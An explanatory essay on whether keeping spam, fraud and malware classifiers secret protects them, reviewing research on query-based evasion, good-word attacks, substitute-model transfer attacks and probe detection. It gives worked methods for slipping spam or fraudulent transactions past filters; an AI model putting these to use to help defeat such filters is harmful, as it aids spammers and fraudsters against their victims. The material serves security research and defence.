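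Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why secrecy often works worse for computers than for armies. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against the tenth, who has seen someone fall in or heard about it from a friend. The defender can restore some of the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones. The 2004 article uses the word "uniqueness" for how close an attack is to a first attempt. In the earlier draft, Swire breaks this down into the number of attacks, how much attackers learn from each one, and how well they pass on what they learn.

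Swire ranks these factors as high or low and doesn't attach numbers to them. A simple calculation nevertheless shows why the number of attacks matters so much. If each independent attempt has a probability $q$ of finding a gap in a hidden filter, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts finds it is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about a 99.3% chance in 5,000. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better, because they won't keep trying things that don't work.

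Depending on secrecy has very different results for bulk spam than for a rare, large fraud, such as a gang forging an invoice to make a company send it €2 million.

| Factor | Bulk spam | Rare, large fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | millions of messages a day | a handful of attempts |
| Learning | easy with an account at the same provider | one refusal, often without a reason |
| Communication | shared software spreads a trick to every customer | gangs may share methods or keep them to themselves |
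| Changing the defence | quick, with plenty of fresh spam to learn from | possible between attempts, but with few examples to learn from |

Three of the four factors count against secrecy for spam, so the operator has to rely on changing the filter quickly. Mason gave the same answer to the problem of public rules. SpamAssassin later did this with a system that automatically extracted new rules from spam sent to decoy addresses. Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset* says the rules were updated every four hours. The project has since discontinued the system.

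Knowledge of an attack can spread more slowly than the table suggests. Swire interviewed network security experts and concluded that it often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers follow somebody else's instructions and don't know how to continue if one step fails. Mason noticed something similar among spammers, many of whom used pirated copies of their software and so couldn't get updates when a filter started catching them.

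Secrecy looks much more useful against the forged invoice. The gang may have only one chance, and if the bank refuses the payment, the gang won't know whether the amount, the new account or the time of day was to blame. It will learn even less if the bank lets the payment appear to go through while somebody phones the company. Swire makes a general exception for surveillance of this sort, because people caught by a hidden camera, unlike those who fall into a pit, don't discover that it's there. But a single failure costs the company €2 million, so the bank would be foolish to make secrecy its only defence.

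The model is hard to apply precisely. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack objected that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that it was often hard. Even SpamAssassin's developers, experts who looked at spam every day, had made a related mistake when they misread whom the hash busters were aimed at.

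The security researcher Dave Aitel was much harsher. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) complained that Swire never defined what made secrecy "effective" and that nobody could test the theory. He also thought Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". Someone looking for flaws in a program usually studies a private copy as many times as they like before attacking a real target, perhaps only once, so counting attacks on the target would miss nearly all of the learning.

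Aitel allowed an exception for web applications, where the researcher often has to probe a program on someone else's machine. The same is true of hosted spam filters and bank fraud models, so Swire's count works better for them than for ordinary software. Aitel's distinction also shows a drawback of publishing them. With a copy of the bank's model, the gang could test versions of its one invoice thousands of times on its own computers, and the bank would see only the final version.

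## How many queries it takes to find a way past a hidden filter

An operator who hides a filter's weights forces a spammer to guess or to experiment. The spammers who beat AOL's hidden system probably experimented, but nobody recorded how many test messages they sent. Hiding the weights protects very little if a few thousand messages are enough, but the weights are nearly as safe as a cipher key if it takes more than anyone could send. Researchers have been working out how many messages are needed since 2005. For simple filters, a bulk spammer can send that many, but the number can be too high for someone with a small target or someone who loses an account after every few failures.

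### What counts as getting past

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek thought was rarely true. In their version, the attacker knows the features but not the weights or the threshold. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see whether it is blocked.

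Anyone can get past a spam filter by sending something harmless, so the problem needs a measure of how much the spammer gives up. Lowd and Meek use a cost function:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here $x^a$ is the message the spammer would ideally send, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest message that gets through. If $c(x)=0$ means that the filter passes $x$, it is

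$$\text{MAC} = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

The toy filter blocks anything that scores above 2.4, and the spammer's ideal message, "pills offer free", scores 3.5. If every change has a cost of 1, the lowest-cost way through is to delete "pills", which reduces the score to 1.5. But then the advertisement no longer mentions the product. The spammer can account for this by giving that deletion a higher cost, such as 10. The minimal cost is then 2, because no other single change is enough but several pairs are, such as adding "meeting" and "thanks".

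A type of filter is learnable in this sense if some method always finds a lowest-cost message with polynomially many queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers describing the filter and the two starting messages. For $n = 1{,}000$ features, $n^2$ is a million, while $2^n$ has 302 digits. If the method only guarantees a message with at most $k$ times the minimum cost, the filter is $k$-learnable. In either case, the attacker doesn't have to learn the whole filter.

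Some filters can't be learned in a practical number of queries. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying exponentially many possibilities. Such a filter works much like a password, so it would be useless for receiving mail from strangers.

### Two messages that differ by one word

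To learn anything from verdicts alone, the spammer needs a message so close to the threshold that one word can change the verdict. Lowd and Meek's paper on good words describes a simple way to find one. The spammer starts with a legitimate message, removes the words that aren't in the spam, then adds the spam's words one at a time until the filter blocks the result.

| Step | Message | Score | Verdict |
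|---|---|---|---|
| start | meeting thanks | −1.2 | passes |
| remove "meeting" | thanks | −0.4 | passes |
| remove "thanks" | (empty) | 0 | passes |
| add "pills" | pills | 2.0 | passes |
| add "offer" | pills offer | 3.0 | blocked |

The spammer can't see the scores, but can tell from the last two verdicts that "offer" has a positive weight, because the two messages differ only in that word. The search needs at most one query for each word to remove or add.

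"Pills offer" scores only 0.6 above the threshold, so the spammer can use it to test other words. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.2 and the message passes, which shows that "meeting" is a good word. Adding "thanks" lowers the score to 2.6, but the filter still blocks the message. It would also have blocked the message if the added word had no effect on the score, so the spammer can't tell that "thanks" is a good word.

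This is partly luck. If the spammer had added "free" before "offer", the search would have stopped at "pills free", which scores 2.5. Adding "thanks" would then lower the score to 2.1, and the message would pass. If the search finds too few good words with one pair of messages, Lowd and Meek suggest starting again from a different pair or using a longer word list.

In a test on two Hotmail filters with a dictionary of 23,000 words, a spammer needed about 3,100 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 4,300 against the maximum entropy filter to find enough legitimate-looking words to get half of the blocked spam through. Searching for the strongest such words took between 62,000 and 69,000 queries.

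### What the theorems guarantee

Those numbers come from two particular filters. Lowd and Meek also proved results for all linear filters, and these depend on whether the features can take any value or only yes or no.

Suppose a payment filter adds 0.01 to the score for every euro and 0.5 for every payment made that day, and a fraudster needs to lower the score by 1. Each euro given up costs the fraudster 1, and each payment given up costs 200. The fraudster could cut the amount by €100, at a cost of 100, or make two fewer payments, at a cost of 400. Because the score and the total cost are both sums over the features, no mix of changes costs less than changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

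The fraudster can find that feature by starting near the threshold and adjusting one feature at a time until the verdict changes. A feature that needs a smaller change has a larger weight. Each query can halve the range still in doubt, so ten queries narrow a range of €1,000 to about €1. Lowd and Meek prove that this method lets an attacker estimate every weight to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, up to an overall scale that doesn't affect the verdicts, and evade the filter at no more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimal cost. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds only about one query per feature. The theorem assumes that every feature can take any value, including half a payment or a negative amount.

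Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so there is no distance to measure. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. A fast method that always worked would also give fast solutions to a huge number of other problems that have no known fast solution.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a set of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For example, a filter might give three words weights of 3, 5 and 8, and a fourth word a weight of 0.5. If it blocks scores above 11, the fourth word matters, because adding it to a message that scores 3 + 8 = 11 gets the message blocked. If it blocks scores above 10, the fourth word never changes the result, because no combination of the first three adds up to exactly 10. Three words have only eight combinations to check, but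 300 words have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

This result gives little support to secrecy. Anyone solving a subset-sum problem already knows all the numbers, so the problem is just as hard for someone who has read the filter's weights. A spammer also doesn't need the exact minimum. Lowd and Meek show that when features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, an attacker can always get through at no more than twice the minimal cost, using polynomially many queries.

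The method starts from the legitimate message and works back towards the ideal spam. It undoes any change that isn't needed to pass the filter, and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. On the toy filter, the spammer starts with "meeting thanks" and restores "pills", "offer" and "free" in turn. The message passes each time, with a final score of 2.3. Removing either "meeting" or "thanks" then gets it blocked. If the spammer must keep "pills", replacing both good words with the removal of "offer" or "free" also fails. After seven queries, the spammer has the full advertisement plus two words, which is the solution with the fewest changes.

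To see why the method can't end up much worse than that, suppose it stops at ten changes when four would have been enough. The best of those four must do at least a quarter of the work of getting the message through. Each of the ten is indispensable, so the strongest nine fall short of the full job, and the weakest two therefore do less than two ninths of it between them. Two ninths is less than a quarter, so the method could have replaced those two with the better one and wouldn't have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two solutions share.)

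The method is limited by its assumption that all changes are equally undesirable to the spammer. Without the rule about keeping "pills", it would have replaced "meeting" and "thanks" with the deletion of "pills" and counted that as an improvement. A spammer can forbid particular changes, but the guarantee doesn't hold if they mind some of the remaining changes much more than others.

### The Hotmail experiment

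Lowd and Meek then tested a faster version of this method on their two Hotmail filters. The simulated spammer could use only one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random ones. They ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
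|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median number of word changes was within 17% of the minimum. The worst run needed 50% more changes than the minimum, although the theorem allows 100% more. The maximum entropy filter took fewer than half as many queries to evade, because its words have stronger effects and the attacker therefore has fewer changes to sort through.

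A shorter word list cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, and the spammer needed only a few extra words. The random list worked about as well as the list of common words, so the spammer gained almost nothing from knowing which words were common in the operator's private data. However, Lowd and Meek chose all the words from those the filters measured, which a real spammer would have to guess.

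The attack failed at the first step in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The simulated spammer could change only words in the message body, and sometimes other features, such as those from the header, determined the classification regardless of the body. The table excludes these runs. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around the problem by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages. But the failures suggest that an operator benefits from using features that are hard to change, whether or not they are secret.

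At one test message a second, 9,000 queries take two and a half hours, 261,000 take three days, and the worst run would take 75 days. A spammer could go faster by testing many words in parallel, and might need fewer queries with another method, since Lowd and Meek designed theirs for ease of analysis rather than efficiency. But a real filter could be harder to get past than their simulated one, which gave consistent answers, never retrained and did not detect the testing.

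### Evading a filter without reconstructing it

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that making a filter too complicated to reconstruct doesn't always prevent evasion. The theorem about continuous features suggests this as a possible defence, because the attacker in it first estimates the weights and then uses them.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Nelson and colleagues studied filters for which either the blocked inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set. Linear filters are the simplest example, and another is an anomaly detector that passes whatever lies within a certain distance of normal behaviour and blocks the rest. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a general convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

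An attacker can avoid that work if the blocked set is the convex one. Suppose a fraudster's ideal transaction has two features, and changing either by one unit costs 1. The fraudster tests four transactions, each with one feature moved up or down by 8, so each costs 8. If the filter blocks all four, convexity means it also blocks everything between them, which includes every transaction costing 8 or less. If one passes, the fraudster has a way through at a cost of 8 and can look for one that costs less. Each round either raises the lower limit on the minimum cost of getting through or reduces the upper limit.

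With $D$ features, each round takes at most $2D$ queries, and few rounds are needed. If the fraudster knows that the minimal cost is between 1 and 100, six rounds are enough to get within 10% of it. For 1,000 features, that is at most 12,000 queries, and most of the boundary remains unknown. Nelson and colleagues also found a version that needs fewer queries than the earlier method for linear filters, and proved that any method needs at least $D$ queries in the worst case.

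If the passed set is the convex one, however, the method needs on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in theory. But for 1,000 features it comes to about $10^{15}$ queries, which would take about 30 years at a million queries a second.

The way the attacker measures cost matters just as much. In a longer version of the work, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson and colleagues consider an attacker who measures changes by straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead of adding them up. When the blocked set is convex, any method for getting within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum may then need at least

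$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. To get within twice the minimal cost, that is about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and more than $10^{62}$ for 1,000. This is a worst case over the whole family of filters, and linear ones remain easy. It also does little for email, since a spammer who changes ten words cares about the ten words rather than the square root of the sum of their squares.

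A filter could therefore be unsafe even if nobody can reconstruct it. But Nelson and colleagues meant their methods mainly for analysts who want to find a filter's weaknesses, and they don't claim that the methods would be easy to use in practice. A spammer may not see every verdict, and it is generally difficult to work out which email would produce a particular set of feature values.

### When the filter gives more than a verdict

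All these results assume that the attacker sees only whether each input passes. If a linear filter returns scores, an attacker can recover it exactly with $D+1$ queries, as Tramèr and colleagues showed on commercial services. Some explanations of a filter's decisions reveal even more than scores.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of these explanations an attacker needs to recover a linear model exactly. The number depends on how the operator measures the size of a change, and one explanation is enough if the operator uses straight-line distance.

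For example, suppose a lender approves an application if $3x + 4y$ is at least 25, where $x$ and $y$ are two suitably scaled features. An applicant with $x = y = 0$ asks what would have been enough, and the lender answers with the nearest approved point by straight-line distance, which is $(3, 4)$. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ gives the ratio of the two weights. The point itself gives the threshold, so the applicant now knows the whole model.

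If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the changes, the nearest approved point is $(0, 6.25)$. The applicant learns how far $y$ alone would have to move and that $y$ counts for at least as much as $x$, but not the exact weight of $x$. For this distance, Otto and colleagues prove that $p+1$ explanations are enough for a model with $p$ features. If the lender leaves a safety margin so that small changes won't undo the result, the attacker also needs an equal number of ordinary verdicts, which doubles the total.

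| Feedback from a linear filter with $p$ continuous features | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | polynomially many, for approximate weights |
| Scores | $p+1$ |
| Nearest approved case, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Nearest approved case, changes added up | $p+1$ |

These results assume exact explanations and features that can take any value, so a real lender's rounded and partial reasons would reveal less. They still matter for the conflict between helping honest applicants and withholding information from fraudsters. An explanation that changes one feature is easier for an applicant to use than one that changes every feature slightly, and in this example it also reveals less. But a gang with many applicants could combine several explanations. Otto and colleagues note that banks often favour linear models because regulators want explainable models, so the results apply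 to a kind of model still in use.

Researchers are still refining these counts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes recent work that compares an attacker who has to learn the target along the way with an ideal attacker who already knows it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats the query budget as one of the main practical limits on copying a model.

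### What a query costs

How many queries are worth sending depends on what the attacker gains from them. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to find a word list that gets 10 million emails past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, they thought even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

The first spammer sends one test for every hundred advertisements, and the second sends ten tests for every person they hope to reach. Suppose again that a delivered message earns a hundredth of a cent. The 10 million emails earn $1,000, so the first spammer profits only if each test costs less than a cent. A month of daily messages to the 1,000 accounts earns $3, so the second spammer profits only if each test costs less than 0.03 cents. A small organisation's hidden filter may therefore be safe because nobody would bother to study it. The filter loses that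 protection if it relies on the same signs of spam as a large provider's.

So far every query has had the same price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is unrealistic, because a platform doesn't mind a user uploading holiday photos but may suspend one whose uploads it keeps blocking. They proposed counting the two kinds of query separately:

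$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $c_0$ is the small cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a query the filter flags as bad. They guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a single account could make at least a thousand times as many harmless queries as flagged ones.

An early method of attacking image classifiers needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, and later methods cut this total by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that the classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every method they tested. A binary search for the boundary between permitted and flagged inputs lands on the flagged side about half the time. An attacker who approaches the boundary in small steps from the permitted side makes many more queries, but the classifier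 flags only the last.

They tried this on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and their modified version took 311, with 79 flagged. Under a rule like Facebook's, which restricted an account for a day after seven violations, the original attack would need about 25 accounts and the modified one about 12. These account counts are estimates, because the service they tested didn't punish flagged queries. The changes to the images were noticeable.

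Avoiding flags can also be wasteful if it takes too many harmless queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that one of the 2023 attacks makes about a million harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the hundred flagged queries use up ten accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit, the million harmless queries use up about 400. The paper's method weighs both kinds of query and reduced the weighted total by up to 40% in some experiments on image classifiers.

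The same reasoning applies to Lowd and Meek's attack, where the number of queries in a theorem is a poor measure of the risk to the attacker. A spammer who tests dictionary words by adding them to "pills offer" will have almost every message blocked, since most words aren't strong enough to get it through. If the provider counts blocked messages against the sender, thousands of tests could badly hurt the sender's reputation, even though each email is nearly free. A fraudster may be even worse off, because one refused payment can lead a bank to cancel a stolen card.

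### Limiting and detecting probes

An operator can slow probing by limiting how many messages each account can send. With a hypothetical limit of 100 a day, one account would need 90 days to send the 9,000 queries of the least demanding Hotmail setting, but 90 accounts could send them in one day. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues observed in *Classifier Evasion* (2010) that attackers already opened several webmail accounts or spread their probes over time to avoid suspicion, although this takes extra skill and computing power. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) studies defences against a similar problem in much larger AI models, which people copy by collecting answers through many accounts. A limit on each account does little to prevent this.

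A provider can also withhold the filter's verdict. The 2006 Virus Bulletin article *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* recommended denying spammers any feedback, such as non-delivery notices or mail server errors. This stops spammers who rely on those replies, but a spammer with an account at the provider can still check the inbox, unless the provider is willing to hide the result from its own customers.

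The operator can also look for the probing. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the attacker less covert, because it starts from the message or transaction the attacker wants to get through. Anyone reading the queries could guess their purpose.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (*When Not to Classify*, 2018) tested ways to detect an attacker's queries to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They argued that random queries are easy to spot, even when spread over many machines, because they look nothing like real digits. Queries made by slightly altering real digits are harder to catch. Their detector caught these with high accuracy when it examined them in batches, but they measured this only from the fourth round of queries onwards. By then, attacks built with the attacker's substitute model already succeeded about 80% of the time, so an attacker who stopped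 early might have learned enough to evade the classifier.

More recent detectors compare each query with earlier ones, since an attacker searching for a boundary tends to submit many near-copies of the same input. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on one image collection and 45 on another, far fewer than most of the attacks described above need. An older detector, Blacklight, also caught the attacks, but it couldn't distinguish them from innocent queries that resembled one another.

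Legitimate messages that resemble a spammer's tests would be a serious problem for a mail provider. A newsletter that greets each subscriber by name produces thousands of messages that differ by one word, just as those tests do. Attackers are also adapting, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack whose queries vary enough to escape Blacklight's comparison.

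Probes can also be hard to notice among ordinary traffic. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes a program that learns to disguise malicious network traffic using only the detector's verdicts. It usually needed between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, though some harder cases, including one with spam traffic, needed more. A single data-centre server handles about 500 connections a second, so 2,000 probes match about four seconds of its normal traffic. According to the paper, too many probes could still set off alarms.

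These defences don't affect an attacker who makes no queries. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), the attacker prepares messages against a substitute spam classifier trained on a different collection of email, and sends nothing to the target until the attack itself. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks are perfectly stealthy but succeed less often, because the attacker hasn't fitted them to the target filter.

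## What knowing the model adds for an attacker

Someone who attacks a hidden filter without sending any queries has to guess what it looks for. The gap between their results and those of an attacker who has read the filter's weights measures how much secrecy helps the operator. If guessing works nearly as well, hiding the filter achieves little, even if learning it would take many queries. Researchers have been measuring this gap since 2004, first for spam and later for malicious files and bank fraud, and it varies greatly between filters.

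### Guessing the words in one person's mail

At a 2004 conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a naive Bayes spam filter he worked on. He later summarised them in his Virus Bulletin article. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

The active attack used a web bug, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, so the sender learns that the message arrived. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 spams padded with random words to a single user and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those that arrived. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam through. He considered the attack impractical, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

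The words that worked were specific to the recipient. The programmer Paul Graham, who did much to popularise Bayesian filters, had predicted this in 2002. He argued that a spammer would need words such as the names of the recipient's friends, which differ for each person, and would have no way to learn them.

But some of those words are public. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had also collected uncommon words that appeared near his own email address on web pages and in postings. About 40% of them were "pure ham", meaning that his filter took them as signs of legitimate mail. This worked less well than the web bug but needed no feedback. Another contributor had occasionally seen spammers use the simpler method of sending the advertisement as a reply to a message the victim had posted on a public list,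 with the original text included. The contributor noted that this costs far more than sending one email to millions of addresses, and doubted that it sold much.

Secrecy therefore gives real protection to a filter trained on one person's mail, mainly because bulk spammers won't research each victim separately. It doesn't protect against flaws in the program itself. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) described an attack, based on how POPFile worked, that could "blind" the filter with a single word.

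### The same words against two filters

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested guessing on two other filters of the period, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. Then they took one short spam that both filters could detect and added between 10 and 400 words to it, running 1,000 trials for each number of words. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, minus a few that sounded like spam.

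CRM114 blocked every version, and the common words tended to raise its spam score. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse.

| Words added | Random dictionary words | Common English words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 blocked, 516 unsure | 16 blocked, 984 unsure |
| 100 | 22 blocked, 978 unsure | 57 unsure, 943 passed |
| 200 | 731 unsure, 269 passed | all passed |
| 400 | 142 unsure, 858 passed | all passed |

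The Virus Bulletin article says that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, although none of those messages passed as legitimate. Whether the attack worked therefore depends on what the user does with "unsure" mail. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little, since 100 common words still got 735 of the 1,000 versions through.

The experiment used a single spam message, and critics objected that it had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Still, knowing which filter the recipient used would have helped a spammer more than knowing any of its weights, because 100 common words could get nearly everything through or nothing at all, depending on the filter.

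### Good words from public text

Lowd and Meek made the most thorough comparison for spam, using their two Hotmail filters. They estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through, depending on how the spammer chose the words.

| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | makes it worse | makes it worse |
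| Most frequent words in Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent in written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent in spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent on Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in Reuters news, rare in spam | 112 | 735 |
| Frequent in written English, rare in spam | 133 | 305 |
| Frequent in spoken English, rare in spam | 159 | 256 |
| Frequent on Usenet, rare in spam | 257 | 149 |
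| Cheaper query method | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Costlier query method | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

Adding random words to spam backfired because most email was spam and much of that spam already contained random words. On average, adding 132 of them left a typical blocked message twice as far over the naive Bayes threshold as before. Frequent words helped the spammer, but around a thousand were needed because many are just as frequent in spam.

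The spammer did far better by comparing two public sources. Lowd and Meek took a month of spam from a public archive and ranked words by how much more often they appeared in a source such as Reuters articles than in the spam. This is nearly the same calculation naive Bayes uses to set its weights, but with news articles in place of private mail. The ranking needed no queries, and 112 words were enough against naive Bayes.

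The best passive figures, 112 and 149 words, understate how many words a spammer would need without knowing which filter was in use. They come from different texts, and the best text for one filter was the worst for the other. A spammer who chose Reuters would have needed 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. The safest choice was spoken English, which needed at most 256 words against either filter. Keeping even the type of learning method secret therefore gave some protection.

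Nobody in this experiment read the weights directly, but the strongest weights limit how much reading them could have helped. Even a spammer who had the whole model would have had to add at least eight words to get a typical blocked message past naive Bayes, and at least two to get it past maximum entropy.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to evade

Naive Bayes weights each word separately, based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes" usually appear together in legitimate mail, each is weighted as if it were independent evidence, and no single word matters very much. Maximum entropy training sets the weights jointly, so it can put most of the weight on whichever word best separates spam from legitimate mail. This makes the filter more accurate but also gives a spammer one very good word to find.

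The average good word had almost the same weight in both filters, about −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy, and only the extreme weights differed. The maximum entropy filter's concentrated weights therefore help a spammer a lot if they can search for the strongest words, but not if they have to guess. Switching from the best passive attack to the query method that used more queries cut the number of words needed about fourfold against naive Bayes and nearly seventeenfold against maximum entropy.

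Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter with a setting that keeps weights small. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, although the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected flattening the weights further to make the filter harder to evade but less accurate on ordinary mail. An operator who chooses the more accurate filter therefore has more reason to keep its weights secret.

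### What cutting off feedback buys

A spammer who gets no feedback can still use a passive attack. Getting half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter then takes at least 149 added words instead of 9.

The extra words make the message longer and may distract the reader from the advertisement, but they cost the spammer almost nothing to send. A filter might look for lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer could copy paragraphs from the web that contained many good words, or use a language model to write sentences around them. The second idea was speculative in 2005, but chatbots can now do it.

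Lowd and Meek concluded that "no spam filter is safe", since attackers can find good words without a single query. That is true of filters shared by many people, like the two they tested, because the words that mark legitimate mail for millions of users also appear in newspapers. Against Graham-Cumming's personal filter, however, random guessing almost never worked, and blocking the web bug stopped the more effective attack.

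If an operator who can't hide the verdicts falsifies some at random, a spammer can still learn from them by repeating each test. When 10% of verdicts are wrong, a spammer who tests each word five times, in slightly different messages, and goes with the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the operator will have misclassified a tenth of everyone's mail. Lowd and Meek also considered adding errors only near the threshold, but the spammer could then infer from the errors that a message was close to it.

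### Why an attack on a copy often works on the original

A spammer can do better than a word list by training a substitute model, and it doesn't have to be an accurate copy. Suppose a spammer trains one on mail from their own inbox and gets these weights for the toy filter's words:

| | pills | offer | free | meeting | thanks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real filter | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
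| Substitute | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.2 |

Every number in the substitute is wrong, and its weight for "thanks" is off by half. But it scores "pills offer free" at 3.3 and blocks it, and when the spammer adds "meeting" and "thanks", the score falls to 2.1 and the message passes. The real filter scores the longer message at 2.3 and also passes it. Both models learned from mail that included pill offers and thank-you notes for meetings, so they make similar mistakes.

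For linear filters one can calculate how much the errors matter. Suppose the features can take any value and an attacker can change them by a total straight-line distance $r$. With the real weights $w$, the attacker can lower the score by $r\lVert w\rVert$. An attacker who follows the substitute's weights $\hat w$ instead lowers the real score by

$$r\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\hat w\rVert}$$

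where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. In this example $\cos\theta$ is about 0.98, so the flawed copy gives the attacker 98% of the effect of perfect knowledge.

The attack can still fail if it stops too early. If the substitute's threshold had been 2.8, "meeting" alone would have been enough to pass it, but the real filter would have scored that message at 2.7 and blocked it. A careful attacker therefore keeps changing the message until it passes the substitute by a margin. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) also recommends a margin because the operator can stop an attack that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

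Biggio and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker works from a copy of the detector instead of the detector itself. They trained each detector of malicious PDFs on 500 files from a collection of 500 malicious and 500 harmless ones. The features were counts of the keywords that describe a file's structure. The simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, because removing parts of a PDF tends to break it.

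One attacker knew the detector completely. Another knew its features and type, but had only 100 files labelled by the detector to train a substitute on. The first nearly always got past a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords, and the second succeeded only slightly less often. Training the substitute on the files' true labels gave similar results, because the detector had labelled almost all of them correctly. Withholding the detector's answers from the attacker would therefore have achieved very little.

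The neural networks they tested were harder to evade, even when the attacker knew the model fully. The attack used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the score fastest. Far from the threshold, the networks' scores hardly changed, so the attack had no direction to follow. It worked much better when the attacker also made the file more like known harmless PDFs, which anyone can collect. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) concludes that an attacker may do better to design the attack on a substitute model whose score changes more smoothly, then try the result on the real detector.

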